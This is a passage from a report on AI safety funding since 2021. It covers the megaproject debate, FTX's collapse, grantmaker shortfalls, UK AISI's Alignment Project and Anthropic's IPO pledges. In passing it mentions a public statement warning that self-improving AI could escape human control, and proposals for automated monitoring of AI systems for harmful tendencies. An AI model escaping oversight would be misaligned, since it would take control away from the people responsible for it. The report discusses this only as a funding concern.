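The user also wanted to pay experts in neighbouring fields to move into alignment, but gave no separate figure for this. The total fits the user's estimate that about 60% of the billion could go to things with good returns. The rest might have to go to a large organisation that would turn ordinary philosophers, mathematicians and programmers into alignment workers. The user worried that bad ideas could become popular there, and thought somebody might need to control the money very tightly.

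Even the 60% looks optimistic, because about half of it was for opportunities that nobody had found yet. The new alignment organisation was the most direct way to buy research, but it would receive only 5% of the billion. The user doubted that it could grow well past 50 people or $5 million a year, given who was available to hire. That is $100,000 per person. At Khorton's figure of $200,000 per person, 50 people would cost $10 million a year, still a tenth of a megaproject.

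The user thought a shortage of people worth hiring limited how fast the field could grow, though this could ease as more people trained. The user also thought returns would fall as more people joined, even if the newcomers were clones of known researchers, because the problem only had so much "surface area" to work on.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than any of them. In the chat, which MIRI (2021) published on 11 November, he said most work in the field seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable. He thought people preferred projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He said more money would not obviously help, because "it just produces more low-quality work".

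Yudkowsky said that the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, were all wrong, but that something might go right if the field had ten more people like Christiano. Yudkowsky did not know how to find such people, and was not sure what to try in alignment himself.

Yudkowsky did have a few ideas for machine learning experiments, which he called stupid. He wanted to test them in sizeable, secret projects with people he could trust, for example with five particular people at Anthropic. A participant in the MIRI chat thought they should be able to find five such people among their acquaintances, and that money could provide the computing power. Yudkowsky's own plans were therefore limited mainly by whom he could trust, and a fairly modest budget might have covered the rest.

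Another participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that they probably agreed that small steps were valuable over several decades, but that the participant expected more time and thought alignment was easier.

The limits on speed also mattered more if human-level AI was close. If it was several decades away, a field that doubled every three years could become very large, and donors could keep their money invested while the field grew. If it was only ten years away, the imaginary organisation would need nine of those years to pass 250 staff.

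## What was later founded, and how much money did AI safety absorb?

No nonprofit AI safety group appears to have spent $100 million in a year by late 2026. Nobody built an institute for thousands of alignment researchers or paid mathematicians as much as sports stars. But several smaller organisations appeared, and one government body started with roughly the amount of funding people had discussed in 2021.

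| Organisation | Started | Connection with the debate | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Already existed | $81.3 billion from its share sale in November 2026 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Already existed | A $36 million grant, reported in 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | None known | $2.7 million from one fund, including its political arm, reported in January 2025 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Founded by a participant | A budget "in the millions" in January 2025 |
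| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | None known | £100 million announced at the start |

According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy has used since November 2025. Even if Redwood spent the whole grant in one year, that would be about a third of a megaproject.

Two participants in the debate later founded organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who had helped write the December 2021 list, started Apollo Research. Elizabeth Barnes, a winner of the Future Fund's competition, started METR. Neither founder had proposed their organisation in the debate, so there is little reason to think the debate led to either one.

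The UK institute began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million of taxpayers' money in April 2023. This was a total, not a yearly budget.

Lack of money doesn't explain why no nonprofit grew larger. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post last updated in January 2025. At that value, the donation could have funded a megaproject for more than six years.

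### Does Anthropic count?

If all of Anthropic counts as a safety project, AI safety has absorbed far more money than anyone in the debate imagined. FTX invested about $500 million in the company in 2022, about fifteen times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to repay creditors. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

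Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it says that most of the work towards its mission happens inside the company, including research on AI safety and interpretability. Because this work also has commercial value, the company does not put it in a separate charity.

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN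 #86*, the centre's newsletter.

The signatories disagree widely. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the "e/acc" movement, which wants AI to develop faster. Some run other AI companies. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for any particular charge, and readers have to judge each charge separately. On the safety pledges, Anthropic did rewrite its main safety policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting after moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down.

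A narrower estimate counts only the cost of Anthropic's safety research. The funding overview includes a guess that 10 to 40 of the company's 164 employees worked on safety in about 2023, at a cost of up to $32 million a year. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees. If the same share of them worked on safety, at the same $600,000 each, the cost would be roughly $190–780 million a year, which would make it a megaproject. But Anthropic may have hired mostly engineers and salespeople as it grew, which would make the safety share smaller. Anyone who accepts the statement's charges would also weigh the research against the danger of the models that fund it.

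### After FTX

The Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, by the overview's estimate. The grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August.

The fund had awarded perhaps $150–200 million across all causes, according to a comment on the EA Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. Some organisations returned money voluntarily, and the charity Effective Ventures repaid some in a settlement. Another Forum user recalled that many people had left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations, but the money disappeared a few months later. More people were then competing for about as much money as before.

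In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers, who for years had told him they lacked promising people and projects, now lacked money. He relied mostly on word of mouth and wasn't sure the shortage would last, but other evidence supports his account. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give, had received some 600 applications. That September, a manager at EA Funds expected its Long-Term Future Fund to fall short by $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

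That shortfall comes to $5.4 million a year, about a twentieth of a megaproject. It was serious for researchers who lived on small grants, but it does not show that the field could have used $100 million more. Not every funder was short of money. One reply to Wentworth said that Open Philanthropy staff blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers.

Nicholas Kross complained in the same year that people were not trying to think of alignment megaprojects. He suggested a permanent basic income for everyone who worked only on alignment, free housing for them in one place, and a network of universities. He thought his list might be the first of its kind on LessWrong or the EA Forum, though the alignment institute proposed in 2022 would surely have belonged on it. He admitted that most of his ideas needed a budget like the American government's. The only reply on the EA Forum added cheaper ideas, such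 as an office to check and formalise researchers' results.

In a LessWrong discussion, Wentworth said he would prefer no funding to government funding, because he thought politicians could not tell good alignment research from bad. He expected that if the field received $100 billion a year, useless projects would make up more than 90% of it and set the standards by which everyone else got grants. He gave cancer research as an example, where he suspected that a tenth of the money might produce about the same benefits.

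Others replied that universities support plenty of specialised work that politicians don't understand, and that private funders of AI safety rarely look closely at technical details either. One attributed France's success in pure mathematics, including 13 of 66 Fields Medals, to its many permanent research posts. But someone else pointed out that mathematicians can check a proof, while it is much harder to check whether alignment research is relevant to real AI systems.

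### From tens to hundreds of millions

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund added about $4 million, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The overview put the cost of safety teams at four AI companies at another $32 million a year. Together, the field's main funders and companies were spending about as much as one megaproject.

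By January 2025, Todd was telling donors that they could find good opportunities. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, he estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Groups doing that work could reach perhaps a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and Todd estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups.

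Todd had just helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million and gave more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained, most of them small. For example, he would have liked SecureBio, which works on biological risks, to receive $1 million instead of $250,000. He wrote his list to show what a donor could do with $10 million, so it is not evidence that the field could use ten times as much. He thought chances to invest large sums in alignment might come later.

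Spending then rose quickly. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that its technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. The team had tripled its staff, and he thought the range of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If he is right, the team had been turning away or missing good projects because it had too few people to assess them. However, he was judging his own team's grants, and safety research often takes years to prove useful.

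In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, put total spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions on AI. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is well above the $40 million that effective altruists gave in 2019.

### Eight hundred applications

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025. It started with over £15 million and reached £27 million after more partners joined, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

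The Alignment Project attracted researchers from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, although Todd had doubted in 2021 that alignment could rely on outsiders. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. So people outside the movement will apply when someone offers to pay them, and they work at far more institutions than there were safety organisations in 2021.

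The numbers are much less useful for judging quality. The institute assessed proposals on relevance, feasibility and originality, among other things, but its announcement doesn't include scores. Many of the 740 or so rejected applications may have been good, or they may have been the pointless kind that Steiner had warned about. The shortlist is a better guide. If the 60 funded projects shared all £27 million, they received £450,000 each on average, and at that rate all 101 shortlisted projects would have cost about £45 million, or roughly $60 million. A funder who wanted to spend $100 million a year would have needed larger projects, more rounds or lower standards.

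### The money returns

In 2026, effective altruists again had reason to ask whether AI safety could absorb huge funding. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees had also pledged shares. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. By the share sale in November, the pledges were worth $112 billion.

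| Source | Value in November 2026 | When it could be available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | about $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest within a year of the sale |

The first two values use the share price on 23 November, and the third uses the sale price. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic described them to investors as "voluntary, revocable". Most of the money may also go to other causes. The company suggests its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. But 1% of the first two sums would be $1.4 billion, enough to fund one megaproject for 14 years.

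So far, little of Anthropic's giving has gone to outside safety research. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. In 2026, the company also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

Unlike FTX's money, the new money comes from legitimately earned shares. Jeff Kaufman, a charity director, told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations of such shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. The shares could still lose value before anyone donates them. Anthropic's fell by about 10% between the end of their first day of trading and the end of their third.

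### How to spend billions

One essay on the EA Forum argued that safety research could not absorb billions, because only a few thousand people worked on AI risk, but that media and political campaigns could, because those industries have experience spending such sums. A blockbuster film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. The essay also argued that safety research achieves little unless laws require companies to use it. AI companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000. Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities and found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected.

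This shows that someone could spend the money, but spending it well is harder. The essay's own example, the documentary *The AI Doc*, had an Oscar-winning director but sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The essay's author blamed the film's distribution and wanted films made for streaming services. A reader suggested asking for $1 million to test what works, then returning in six months with a plan for $100 million, which seems sensible.

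Much of the new money could not pay for politics. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, and it matches employees' donations only to charities, which face limits on lobbying. Employees could still give to campaigns without the match, and some already do.

Others wanted to train grantmakers first. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people were seriously assessing AI safety grants, and three of them had handled Coefficient Giving's $140 million in 2025. Without advice, new donors might leave their money in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on to charities. Supporters also wanted more independent grantmakers, so that one funder's blind spots would matter less. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger,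 expected the organization to grow but not to dominate.

A critic replied that hiring grantmakers wouldn't help enough, because each can assess only a limited number of proposals. The critic preferred paying for results, through prizes or promises to buy safety tools that meet a standard. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight led 26 teams to spend over $100 million. But it is easy to check whether a spacecraft has reached space, whereas a prize for alignment would face the problem Rethink Priorities found in 2022, that nobody had a suitable question.

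*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, proposed buying computing power and the work of AI agents instead of hiring many more people. A team would begin with $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If spending more on the automated system clearly produced more safety, the funder would give $14 million and then $108 million. Only $8 million of the last grant would go to staff and other overheads, whereas a charity of the kind Khorton described would have spent about $50 million of a similar budget on salaries.

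The plan needs a measure of safety that avoids Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The author suggested counting the distinct, seriously harmful tendencies that a system finds inside AI models and having experts check the results. The author accepted that every such measure might fail, and said the funder should stop if that happened. A commenter replied that $100 million was a significant part of all the money for reducing extreme risks from AI, so a project of that size should solve a significant part of the problem. Another feared that each organisation would work alone to improve its own score.

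The author thought the approach would suit monitoring (watching AI systems for harmful behaviour) better than conceptual research, where the models of the time produced few good ideas. Monitoring was also Apollo's field, and the company was building a product around it. The staged grants limit a funder's loss to $5 million if the first test fails.

*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, compiled in late 2025, includes rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour by themselves or others. It says that donors still had much better opportunities than the ideas it lists, and that they should take those opportunities first.

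Some organisations might have to refuse the new money. METR does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives, because it needs to judge their models impartially. A commenter on the EA Forum post about unfinished conversations suggested that other groups should disclose how much they receive from people with a stake in AI companies, and perhaps limit how much of their budgets comes from such donors. People whose wealth is in Anthropic shares are also unlikely to fund groups that want to stop AI development.
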